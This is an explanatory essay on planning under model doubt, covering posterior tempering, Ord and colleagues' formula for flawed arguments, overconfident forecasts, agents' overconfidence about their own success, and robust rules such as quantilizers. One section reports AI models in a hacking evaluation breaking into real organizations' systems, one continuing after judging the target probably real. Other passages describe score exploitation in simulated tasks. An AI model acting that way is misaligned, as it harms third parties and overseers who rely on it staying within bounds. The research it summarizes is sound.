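When w is below 1, each observation counts for less. If w is 0.1, 100 treatments move the odds to about 2 to 1 instead of 800 to 1, and the program needs about 240 treatments before it will buy the policy. By then, about 120 treatments will have succeeded, while 96 would be expected at a success rate of 0.4. The difference is more than three standard deviations, so a check can stop the purchase.

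Without the check, tempering only delays the mistake. The odds still favour 0.4, and they reach 800 to 1 after 1,000 treatments. The company could keep lowering w as data arrive, and *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026) allows w to depend on sample size. But if w falls in inverse proportion to the number of treatments, the odds stop growing, and the program would never reach high confidence in a true hypothesis either.

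According to *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026), a single value of w also cannot in general give the right amount of uncertainty for every quantity a model estimates. Suppose the company's database contains ten copies of each algae count, and the program treats them as separate measurements. Setting w to 0.1 corrects for this exactly. But if the same model also estimates rainfall from readings that are separate, that setting makes its range for rainfall about three times too wide.

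## How often confident models turn out wrong

A planner that can't detect its model's faults by examining the model itself can still estimate how often similar models have been wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives a formula for combining that estimate with the probability the model produces. The paper is about catastrophes that scientists consider almost impossible, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth, but the formula works for any plan.

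### A formula for overall confidence

An expert's calculation of a risk gives the right figure only if the argument behind it is sound. If the argument has a flaw, the risk may be quite different. The overall risk is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each case is:

P(failure) = P(failure | sound) · P(sound) + P(failure | flawed) · P(flawed)

Suppose a model puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is flawed, in which case the risk is 1%. The possibility of a flaw adds 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000, which brings the overall risk to about 1 in 100,000. That is ten thousand times the model's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so if the disaster happens, the model was almost certainly flawed.

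A smaller reported risk would hardly change this result. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a black hole made by the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. With the same two extra numbers, the overall risk would still be 1 in 100,000, even if the argument showed that the disaster was impossible, because only the first term would become zero.

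For a plan's chance of success, the formula becomes

overall confidence = confidence within the model · P(sound) + P(success | flawed) · P(flawed).

Suppose the water company's program gives a treatment a 97% chance of success, but there is a 10% chance that the model is flawed, in which case the treatment would work half the time. Overall confidence is then 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 50% = 92.3%. Improving the plan until the model gives it a 99.99% chance of success would raise overall confidence only to 95.0%. No plan can exceed 95% unless the company makes a flaw less likely or less damaging.

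Doubt about a model can also raise a forecast. If the program had given the treatment a 3% chance, the same calculation would give 7.7%. Ord and colleagues point out that doubt raises a risk estimate only when the reported risk is lower than the risk if the argument is flawed. A one-in-a-billion estimate almost certainly meets that condition. For moderate risks, a small chance of a flaw makes little difference, perhaps changing 10% to 10.001%.

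### Finding the two extra numbers

Ord and colleagues count an argument as sound if its theory and its model are *adequate* and its calculations are correct. A model is adequate if it predicts the relevant features of the world as precisely as the question requires, so a harmless omission is not a flaw. The probability that the argument is sound is then

P(sound) = P(theory adequate) · P(model adequate | theory adequate) · P(calculations correct).

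History has examples of each kind of failure. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His physical theory was inadequate because nobody then knew about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within.

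The standard example of an inadequate model is the Castle Bravo test of March 1, 1954, in which the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands. Its designers at Los Alamos predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15. They understood the nuclear theory, but their model left out a reaction of lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb, and that reaction supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

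The designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. That is 9 megatons above the midpoint of their range, or 4.5 times the distance from the midpoint to either end. The range reflected their uncertainty about the reactions in their model, but not the possibility that the model left one out. The designers were experts in a hard science and had strong reasons to be careful, but they still missed the reaction.

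Ord and colleagues use hospital dosing errors to estimate how often calculations go wrong. Hospital staff give about 1–2% of drugs in the wrong dose, even though a patient's life may depend on it. Risk analysts have more time to check their work, so Ord and colleagues suggest one mistake per thousand simple calculations as a reasonable guess for them. Longer arguments have more steps that can go wrong. A safety analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an accelerator in New York State, took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one.

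Journals retract about 1 in 16,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical model implies that they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Serious flaws are presumably even more common, since many never lead to a retraction.

The chance of failure when the argument is flawed is harder to estimate, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. The New York accelerator had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in its safety analysis. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but anyone doing such an analysis must live on a planet that has survived. After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original limit.

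A planner can work out how low the chance of disaster given a flawed safety argument must be for the risk to be acceptable, rather than guess that chance. Ord and colleagues do this for the LHC, which might, in the worst case, kill all 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume such a low figure without further argument.

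Additional arguments help if they can fail independently. The LHC's safety report argued that black holes would decay, that any stable ones could not lose their electric charge, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a million. The real chance is probably higher, because arguments about the same physics can share a mistake.

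### Error bars on physical constants

Physicists publish a range of uncertainty with each measurement, and later measurements show whether the range was wide enough. In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) checked old estimates against newer, more precise ones. They defined a *surprise index* as the share of new values that fall outside the old estimate's 98% range. The index should be 2%, but it was 7% for 306 estimates of particle properties. In seven smaller sets of estimates, it ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

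The physicists' ranges were too narrow, but people do even worse in psychological experiments, where 20–45% of true values typically fall outside the ranges that people are 98% sure contain them.

Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, extended the test to 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He compared pairs of measurements of the same quantity by dividing the difference between them by their combined standard uncertainty:

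z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

For example, measurements of 100 ± 3 and 120 ± 4 differ by 20, and their combined uncertainty is √(9 + 16) = 5, so z is 20/5 = 4. If errors were normally distributed and scientists judged their size correctly, z would exceed 2 in about 5% of pairs and would almost never exceed 5.

| Measurements | z above 2 | z above 3 | z above 5 | Limit that contains 95% of pairs |
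|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected with normal errors | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% | 1.96 |
| Medicine | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% | 3.5 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% | 3.7 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% | 4.0 |
| Fundamental constants | 22% | 14% | 7.8% | 7.2 |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 23% | 12% | 9.0 |

The constants include the speed of light and Newton's gravitational constant, so large disagreements were frequent even for very important quantities. But that row covers only seven quantities, and the extremes become rarer without the gravitational constant, which is notoriously hard to measure.

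Based on the last column, medical researchers would have to widen their 95% ranges by a factor of 3.5/1.96, or about 1.8, to contain 95% of the differences. The laboratories in the last row would have to widen theirs by a factor of about 4.6. But a single factor doesn't correct the extremes, because the errors have heavy tails. Among the medical pairs, 3 in 1,000 had a z above 10. A z of 10 is still 5.6 after the widening, and normal errors would exceed 5.6 only about twice in 100 million pairs.

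Omitted variables explain some of these surprises. Physicists at CERN's electron–positron collider found unexpected variations in the magnetic field that affected their measurements of a particle's mass. They eventually traced the variations to electric current leaking from a nearby railway. Nobody had thought of trains during the collider's first five years. Repeating the measurement would not have removed the error while the trains kept running.

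### Population, energy and nuclear reactors

Plans often depend on forecasts, which may be less reliable than measurements. *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (Shlyakhter, 1994) examined the United Nations' 1972 projections of countries' 1985 populations and three sets of US government projections of 1990 energy use. Each projection had a central figure with a low and a high variant. The forecasters hadn't said how likely the true value was to fall between the variants, so Shlyakhter assumed a probability of 68% and treated the distance from the central figure to either variant as one standard deviation.

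Large errors were far more common than they would be under a normal distribution. The curves he fitted imply that the chance of an error of more than three standard deviations is about 10% for physical measurements and about 32% for the population and energy projections, compared with 0.3% for a normal distribution. These curves leave out the worst errors. In the energy data, for example, he excluded 47 of the 182 sectors projected in 1983 because the true value was more than 100 standard deviations from the forecast.

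The forecasters remained just as overconfident when they had better information. The energy projections made in 1987 were somewhat closer to the truth than those made in 1983, but their ranges were also narrower, so outcomes fell outside them about as often. The errors in physicists' measurements of the neutron's lifetime also shrank over the years, but stayed just as large relative to the stated uncertainty.

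Studies of nuclear reactors estimate the risk of an accident by listing the ways one could happen and adding up their probabilities. Engineers call doubt about what the list omits *completeness uncertainty*, and distinguish it from doubt about the probabilities of the listed accidents.

The best-known early study of reactor accidents, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The world's power reactors have now run for a combined total of roughly 20,000 years, so at that rate we would expect about one core to have melted. At least five have: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima.

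This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. A single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so they count as one accident and the total is three. If the expected number is one, there is an 8% chance of three or more. The study also covered American reactors, whose design differs greatly from Chernobyl's. The record suggests that the estimate was too low for the world's reactors as a whole, but it can't show by how much.

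### AI agents predicting their own success

An *AI agent* is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions. Researchers can ask an agent to estimate its chance of success, then check whether it succeeded. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that the agent should forecast whether it will eventually complete the whole task, since many different sequences of steps can lead to success. This overall confidence should already allow for the agent's own mistakes.

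In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), researchers asked language models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used longer tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They drew 100 at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems that require an average of 107 lines of changes across about four files. For each task, one agent wrote a solution and another agent, built on the same language model, estimated the chance that it worked. The second agent could read the code but couldn't run it.

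| Language model | Average predicted success | Actual success | Chance of ranking a success above a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

In the last column, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Agents that had seen only the task and the original code did slightly better, at 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64, though these differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution draws attention away from how hard the task is. In one case, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success before any work began, because the solution needed an exact setting name that the agent couldn't look up. The estimate after the work was 82%, but the solution failed.

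Subtracting 38 points from every GPT estimate would correct the average, and Kaddour and colleagues found that a slightly more elaborate adjustment almost eliminated the gap between estimates and observed frequencies. But the adjustment couldn't identify which solutions would fail. If an agent's estimates barely distinguish good solutions from bad ones, the corrected forecast will be close to 35% for every task.

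Asking the second agent to look for bugs rather than judge whether the solution was correct reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. GPT's estimates fell almost equally for successes and failures, so this too only lowered the average. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for failures, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

Agents were not overconfident at every stage. When Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates of the chance of success three quarters of the way through the work, Claude's estimates averaged 17%, below its actual success rate of 27%. But confidence had fallen by an average of 46 points on tasks that succeeded and 38 points on those that failed, so a large fall did not signal failure.

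More recent measurements are similar. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) compares small language models with larger ones on command-line tasks. The researchers asked each model to estimate its chance of success before it acted. On the easier of two sets of tasks, the average overestimate ranged from 13 points for the large model GLM-5.2 to 38 points for the small model Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder set, the range rose to 15 to 41 points because the models' predictions fell by less than their success rates did.

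These gaps of 13 to 55 points are much larger than the discount for a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, but they are not a universal discount. Kaddour and colleagues chose a benchmark on which the leading models of the time solved only 23–44% of the problems. An agent that always estimates a 75% chance of success is overconfident on such tasks but underconfident on tasks it nearly always solves. The agents also judged their chances directly instead of calculating a probability from an explicit world model. For a planner that does calculate one, this evidence is a better reason to check the planner's record than to subtract any particular number.

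### A false premise about the setting

An agent can also go wrong because someone gave it a false description of its situation. Anthropic disclosed such a case in July 2026 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. The company was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. The models were told that everything was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside contractor had left the internet available. In six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, models broke into the real systems of three organizations.

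According to Anthropic, the models at first treated these systems as part of the exercise, but they responded differently as signs grew that the systems were real. One model wrote in its reasoning that it had probably reached a real company, but continued anyway. In two of its four runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. A second model noted early that its actions would be wrong on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026, and it interpreted later signs that the systems were real as part of the simulation. A third model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

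Bayes' rule explains how an agent can keep such a belief despite so much evidence. Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation, and it makes three independent observations, each ten times as likely in the real world. The odds in favour of a simulation fall from about 1,000 to 1 to about even. But test designers often add realistic details on purpose. If a detail is as likely in a simulation as in the real world, it should not change the odds, and the agent could see thousands of such details and remain 99.9% sure. It would need to look for something that a simulation could not easily contain.

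A model could hold the same false belief in other runs without reaching a real system, so six runs in 141,006 doesn't measure how often the models' beliefs were wrong. Anthropic also cautions that these were three isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison of models. The account comes from the models' developer, which was arranging an outside review when it published the report. The incidents do show that a false premise can lead a capable agent to do serious harm while carrying out its assigned task, and that new evidence doesn't always correct the premise.

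### Objections to discounting by track record

A planner has to choose which past cases to compare itself with, and that choice greatly affects how much it should discount its confidence. Retracted papers suggest a flaw rate of 0.1–1%. In one sample of papers from two leading journals, 11% of statistical results contained errors, and audits have found errors in around 88% of spreadsheets. If the company's treatment has a 97% chance of working according to the model and a 50% chance when the model is flawed, overall confidence is 96.95% with a flaw rate of 0.1% and 55.6% with a rate of 88%. If the default treatment works 90% of the time, the new one is better only if the chance of a flaw is below about 15%, so the choice of comparison could determine which treatment the planner should recommend.

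The formula should use the rate of errors large enough to affect a decision, and most spreadsheet errors may be too small to do so. Error rates also depend on the kind of task. Bailey found that six leading national laboratories had few extreme disagreements when they measured physical standards such as length and mass, but many more when they measured things like the mercury in salmon. A planner should therefore prefer its own record on similar plans to a general reputation for accuracy. As in the mussel example, an observed success rate needs little or no discount, because it already includes past failures.

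A planner with no record of similar cases still has to use some probability estimate. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on judging the risks of AI, gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. The engineers who had warned against the launch had no large statistical trials to draw on either. The essay argues that such probabilities are often imprecise and contested, but that there is no alternative to using them when a choice is unavoidable and doing nothing is one of the options.

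The record may also look worse than it is because people remember disasters. Castle Bravo is famous because the prediction failed, and few people retell the tests that went as expected. We can't calculate a failure rate from a list of such stories because it leaves out most of the successes. The systematic studies are less open to this criticism, since they count successes too, but selective publication could still distort them if journals favour surprising results.

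Bailey's comparisons between laboratories help to answer that concern. Each laboratory measures the same object or sample without knowing the expected value or the other laboratories' results, so nobody can select results for being surprising. These measurements still disagreed most often. In physics, selection may even hide errors. Measurements published close together in time tend to agree better than measurements published further apart, which suggests that expectations or shared methods influence the results. Bailey thinks removing the influence of expectations would probably make extreme disagreements more common.

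A third objection is that the discount is itself a model and may be wrong. Ord and colleagues reply by applying their formula to their own argument. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are mistaken and that people should take reported risks at face value. The risk in the earlier example would be 0.9 × 1 in a billion plus 0.1 × 1 in 100,000, or about 1 in a million. That is a tenth of the discounted figure but still a thousand times the reported one.

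This reply works because the larger risk dominates the average, which also makes the method easy to abuse. Anyone could claim that a harmless act has a small chance of ending the world because all our theories might be wrong. Ord and colleagues answer with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody knows how that could destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. The doubt matters only when there is reason to think a flaw in our theories would make one option worse than the other.

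A planner can test its discount if it makes enough forecasts. Suppose it lowers its confidence from 97% to 92% for each of 100 similar but independent plans. If the discount is right, about 8 plans should fail, give or take 3. If the discount is unnecessary, about 3 should fail. No record will ever be long enough to check a risk of one in a billion this way. Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether the same model correctly predicts smaller and more common accidents, although a model could pass that test and still omit the cause of the largest accident.

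## Decision rules for a planner that doubts its model

A planner can use a record of past errors to decide how far to lower its confidence. But many planners lack a useful record, and lowering every forecast by the same amount would not change how the plans rank. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have therefore proposed rules for choosing a plan that account for doubt about the model.

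### A penalty on rival distributions

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed the *multiplier rule*, which scores a plan by how badly it could turn out if the model's probabilities were somewhat wrong. Let P be the model's distribution over outcomes and P′ a rival distribution. For each rival, the planner takes the plan's expected value under P′ and adds λ times the relative entropy of P′ from P. The plan's score is the lowest total:

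score = min over P′ of [ Σ P′ · u + λ · Σ P′ · ln(P′/P) ]

The second term is a penalty that keeps far-fetched rivals from determining the score. When λ is large, only rivals close to the model matter, so the score is close to the ordinary expected value. Lowering λ lets more distant rivals affect the score and makes the planner more cautious.

The planner doesn't have to search through the rivals, because the minimum has a closed form:

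score = −λ ln E[exp(−u/λ)]

The expectation uses the model's own probabilities. The worst rival model is found by multiplying each of these probabilities by exp(−u/λ) and rescaling them to sum to 1, which shifts probability toward bad outcomes.

Suppose plan A yields 10 with probability 0.99 and −100 otherwise, while plan B yields 7 for sure. At λ = 50, A's good outcome gets a weight of 0.99 × e^(−0.2) = 0.811 and its bad outcome gets 0.01 × e² = 0.074. The total is 0.884, so A's score is −50 × ln 0.884, or about 6.1. In the worst rival model, the chance of the bad outcome is 0.074/0.884 = 8.4%.

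| λ | Chance of the bad outcome in the worst rival | Expected value of A there | Penalty | Score of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 1% | 8.90 | 0 | 8.90 |
| 100 | 2.9% | 6.76 | 1.26 | 8.02 |
| 50 | 8.4% | 0.81 | 5.33 | 6.14 |
| 20 | 71% | −68.31 | 53.62 | −14.69 |

Plan B scores 7 at every λ because it yields 7 under every rival model. The planner therefore chooses A when λ is above about 61 and B when it is below.

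*Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2015) describes a version that replaces the penalty with a limit. The planner considers only rivals whose relative entropy from the model is at most C, and scores each plan by its lowest expected value among them. Plan A has an expected value of 7 under the rival that puts the chance of the bad outcome at 2.7%. That rival's relative entropy from the model is 0.010, so the planner switches to B when C exceeds 0.010.

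The multiplier rule's closed form is also the formula for a planner that trusts its model completely but dislikes risk. The rule therefore penalizes a bet on a fair die as much as an untested treatment with the same payoffs and probabilities, although the planner has far more reason to trust the die's probabilities.

### Several models, none of them trusted

*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) extends the rule to a planner with several *structured* models, which rest on scientific theory or evidence. The planner fears that none of them is correct, so it surrounds them with a "protective belt" of *unstructured* models, which are all the other distributions. There is no reason to believe any particular one of these, but the planner uses them to see how much a plan could suffer if the structured models were somewhat wrong.

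The penalty now depends on a rival model's relative entropy from the nearest structured model. To compute the score, the planner applies the closed form to each structured model and takes the lowest result. Suppose the planner has a second structured model, in which plan A's bad outcome has a 2% chance. Under that model, A has an expected value of 7.8 and a multiplier score of 6.1 at λ = 100.

| Rule | Score of A | Choice |
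|---|---|---|
| Expected value, first model only | 8.9 | A |
| Multiplier rule at λ = 100, first model only | 8.0 | A |
| Lowest expected value in the two models | 7.8 | A |
| Both models with a protective belt at λ = 100 | 6.1 | B |

The third row is the *maxmin* rule, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave a formal foundation in 1989. A maxmin planner scores each plan by its lowest expected value across a fixed set of models. If the highest chance of failure in any of those models is 2%, the planner gives that chance full weight and ignores a 2.1% chance. The protective belt has no such cutoff, because its penalty rises gradually with distance.

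Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues show that their rule reduces to maxmin when λ becomes infinite. A maxmin planner doesn't know which of its models is right, but it behaves as if one of them were. If every model gives plan A a higher expected value than plan B, a maxmin planner always prefers A, but a planner with a belt may choose B. It does so in the table, where both models give A the higher expected value.

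Taking the lowest score is the most cautious way to combine the models. Formenti describes a more general version that keeps the belt around each model but allows other ways to combine them. With a simple average, A would score (8.0 + 6.1)/2 = 7.05 and narrowly beat B.

Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues prove that doubt of this kind cannot change the planner's choice, whatever the value of λ, when each plan can only succeed or fail and all the structured models agree on which plan is more likely to succeed. Suppose the water company's only model gives a new treatment a 97% chance of success and the default a 90% chance. At λ = 1, their multiplier scores are 0.95 and 0.84. The new treatment also scores higher at every other λ, even if the company has used the default for years and has never tried the new treatment.

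The company can account for that difference by adding a structured model in which the new treatment works only 80% of the time and the default still works 90%. The default then ranks higher under both maxmin and the belt. So the choice of structured models can matter more than the choice of λ.

### Events that every model rules out

The multiplier rule guards against wrong probabilities for listed events, but not against omitted events. Suppose plan B seems certain to pay 7 only because nobody has thought of an event that would turn the 7 into a loss of 1,000. If a rival model gives this event a chance of 1 in 1,000, the event adds 0.001 × ln(0.001/0) to the relative entropy, which makes it infinite. The penalty is then infinite too, so B keeps its score of 7 at every λ.

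A different measure of distance would not solve the problem within this theory. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues assume that a planner is indifferent between two plans if they are certain to have the same result under every structured model. If every structured model rules out a tsunami, for example, the planner must rank a nuclear plant with a sea wall equal to one that costs the same but has no wall. A rival can therefore affect the score only if it assigns zero probability to every event that all the structured models rule out.

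Adding one model that lists the event removes the infinite penalty, but the result can then depend heavily on the guessed probability. The rule ignores B's disaster if the planner gives it a probability of zero. A probability of one in a million lowers B's expected value by only 0.001, but it lowers B's multiplier score from 7 to 4.7 at λ = 100, and to −309 at λ = 50, because exp(1,000/50) is about 485 million.

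Watson and Holmes describe an older method that also allows for an unlisted event. The planner gives its model a weight of 1 − ε and assigns the remaining ε to any distribution in a class of "contaminants". If that class includes a disaster that could cause a loss of 1,000 under either plan, and ε is 1%, then A is worth at least 0.99 × 8.9 − 10 = −1.2 and B at least 0.99 × 7 − 10 = −3.1. A stays ahead because the disaster threatens both plans, but B would be far better if it threatened only A. As with a catch-all hypothesis, someone still has to decide how bad the unnamed event could be and which plans it could affect.

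### Sampling from trusted plans

Other rules limit the search. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer* in a 2016 paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of plans, such as the plans experienced engineers would choose, weighted by how often they would choose each one. It ranks those plans by predicted value and picks one at random from the top fraction q. At q = 1 it imitates the engineers, and as q approaches zero it picks the highest-scoring plan they might ever choose.

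A quantilizer selects any given plan at most 1/q times as often as the engineers do, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times theirs. If q = 0.1, that is at most ten times. This bound holds even if nobody knows which plans are harmful or why, so unlike the multiplier rule, it covers harm from omitted variables and omitted possibilities.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the plans that engineers choose is secretly disastrous, and that the model gives exactly those plans its highest scores. If the scores are normally distributed, the results are:

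| q | Average score, in standard deviations above the engineers' average | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 100% |

This is the worst case the bound allows. If the disastrous plans were spread evenly over the ranking, the chance of choosing one would stay at 0.1% for every q. Demski and Garrabrant warn that lowering q seems to improve performance until it leads to failure, possibly suddenly.

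The guarantee depends on random selection, because a planner that always took the same plan from the top 10% might always take a disastrous one. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the same objection applies to planners that maximize a score minus a penalty for unusual actions. Such a planner still settles on a single action, and if the possible actions form a continuum, there is no limit to the harm it might do.

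Carey states the guarantee in terms of the score and a hidden effect that the score leaves out. If the hidden effects of the trusted plans cost at most k on average, and no plan has a hidden benefit, the true value of a quantilizer's choice averages at least

average score of the top fraction q − k/q.

The condition about hidden benefits matters because they can mask harm in the trusted distribution. Suppose the engineers' plans have an average hidden cost of 1, but individual plans can have hidden benefits of up to 1. The top tenth might have a hidden cost of 19 each while the others have a hidden benefit of 1, since 0.1 × 19 − 0.9 × 1 = 1. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could then lose 19 rather than 10. If hidden benefits have no limit, only imitation keeps a guarantee, unless hidden harms are limited. In that case, either imitation or full optimization has the best guarantee.

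*When to use quantilization*, a forum essay, argues that for a fully general task it is apt to assume hidden effects can be unlimited in either direction, because actions can have complex later consequences. Quantilizers would then suit only narrower tasks, where people either write down everything important or reliably show it in what they do.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, the planner had to make a one-legged robot hop forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward. In another, a pinball program could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. Programs trained to maximize the score exploited it in all three tasks and did badly on the real goal. Quantilizers, trained on the best-scoring human demonstrations, did better than those programs in all three. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer clearly beat plain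 imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. Pinball was the only task in which quantilizers had a theoretical guarantee.

The bound also weakens when a quantilizer makes a series of choices. Ten choices with q = 0.1 can make a sequence 10¹⁰ times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. A harmful sequence that engineers would follow once in a trillion times could then occur 1% of the time. The planner can avoid this by ranking whole plans and sampling once. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to multi-step problems and gives an efficient algorithm, under an assumption about how hidden costs at different steps are related.

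### An agent that assumes the worst

A quantilizer doesn't learn which of its models is right. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized agent that combines maxmin with Bayesian learning. It works in four steps:

1. The agent gives every world model in a large class some probability and updates these probabilities as it observes the world.
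2. It takes the most probable models, in order, until they cover more than a share β of the total probability.
3. It looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward among those models.
4. If a mentor might do much better, or if every policy has a worst-case value of zero, the mentor chooses the next action instead.

Suppose three models have probabilities of 80%, 17% and 3%. A new policy is worth 0.9 in the first, 0.8 in the second and 0 in the third, while a familiar one is worth 0.6 in all three. With β = 0.95, the agent considers only the first two models, which have a combined probability of 97%. It chooses the new policy because its worst case is 0.8, compared with 0.6 for the familiar one. With β = 0.99, the agent must also include the third model, which lowers the new policy's worst case to 0, so it chooses the familiar one.

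Cohen and Hutter prove that for any event of a certain computational complexity, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it. For each such event, the agent's model class contains a model that makes the same predictions as the true one until the event happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, every observation fits both models equally well. If the pessimism parameter β is high enough, the model that predicts zero reward probably stays among those the agent considers. Causing the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or lets the mentor choose.

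The required pessimism can be extreme. The chance that the agent breaks the precedent is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the twin's initial probability. If w is one in a million, keeping that chance below 1% requires a β of 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that the agent could first watch the mentor for a long time, which would raise the probability of the truth and of its twins. If w rose to 1 in 2,000, a β of 0.999995 would be enough.

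The proof assumes realizability, meaning that the true environment is in the agent's class of models. This assumption would be mild if the class included every computable environment, as AIXI's does, but Cohen and Hutter offer no practical algorithm except for very simple classes. The theorem would protect a real agent with a smaller class only against events that the agent's models can represent, including events that nobody has named.

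The agent also avoids unprecedented good events, since the theorem doesn't distinguish them from bad ones. If nobody has ever cleared a certain strain of algae, the agent probably won't be the first to do it. It can still outperform its mentor by making better use of familiar actions. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time. In general, the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, but Cohen and Hutter don't say how long this can take.

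Their guarantee also covers only the final action that causes an event. An agent could raise the copper in a reservoir to just below a level never reached before, and the mentor's next routine dose could push it past that level. Safety is therefore guaranteed only if the mentor avoids the catastrophe even in situations the agent has created.

### Setting λ, q and β

A critic could say that these rules replace doubtful probabilities with even more doubtful numbers. Nobody can observe λ, and Demski and Garrabrant ask where a quantilizer's trusted distribution should come from and how to choose the acceptable risk. The choice of distance measure also affects the result. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues discuss an alternative to relative entropy that, in simple cases, scores a plan by its expected value minus its variance divided by 2λ. With this alternative and λ = 50, plan A scores 7.7 rather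 than 6.1 and beats plan B.

A planner can often avoid choosing λ by finding the value at which its decision changes. For plans A and B, this is about 61. In terms of probability, plan A has the higher expected value as long as the chance of its bad outcome is below 2.7%, compared with 1% in the model. An engineer may have no opinion about λ but a good idea of whether 2.7% is plausible. Watson and Holmes similarly recommend checking how stable the best action is as the model varies, since an error that ruins one decision may not affect another.

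When the planner does need a value for λ, it can use its data to choose one. For each λ, it can work out the worst rival and check whether its records already rule that rival out. Suppose plans like A have had one bad outcome in 100 attempts. If the true rate were 2.9%, as in the worst rival at λ = 100, the chance of seeing at most one would be 20%, so the planner can't dismiss that rival. At the 8.4% that goes with λ = 50, the chance would be only about 1 in 600, which makes λ = 50 seem too cautious. But if the record were ten attempts with no bad outcome, a rate of 8.4% would produce it 42% of the time, and λ = 50 would be reasonable. A value of λ that is right for a planner with little experience can therefore be too cautious for one with more.

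The best q for a quantilizer balances a higher score against more hidden harm. Suppose the engineers' plans have normally distributed scores, with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and an average hidden harm of k = 1.

| q | Average score | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 2 | 6.0 |
| 0.18 | 14.6 | 5.6 | 9.0 |
| 0.1 | 17.5 | 10 | 7.5 |
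| 0.01 | 26.7 | 100 | −73.3 |

The best guarantee is at q = 0.18. If k were 3, the best q would be about 0.4, with a guarantee of only 2.2.

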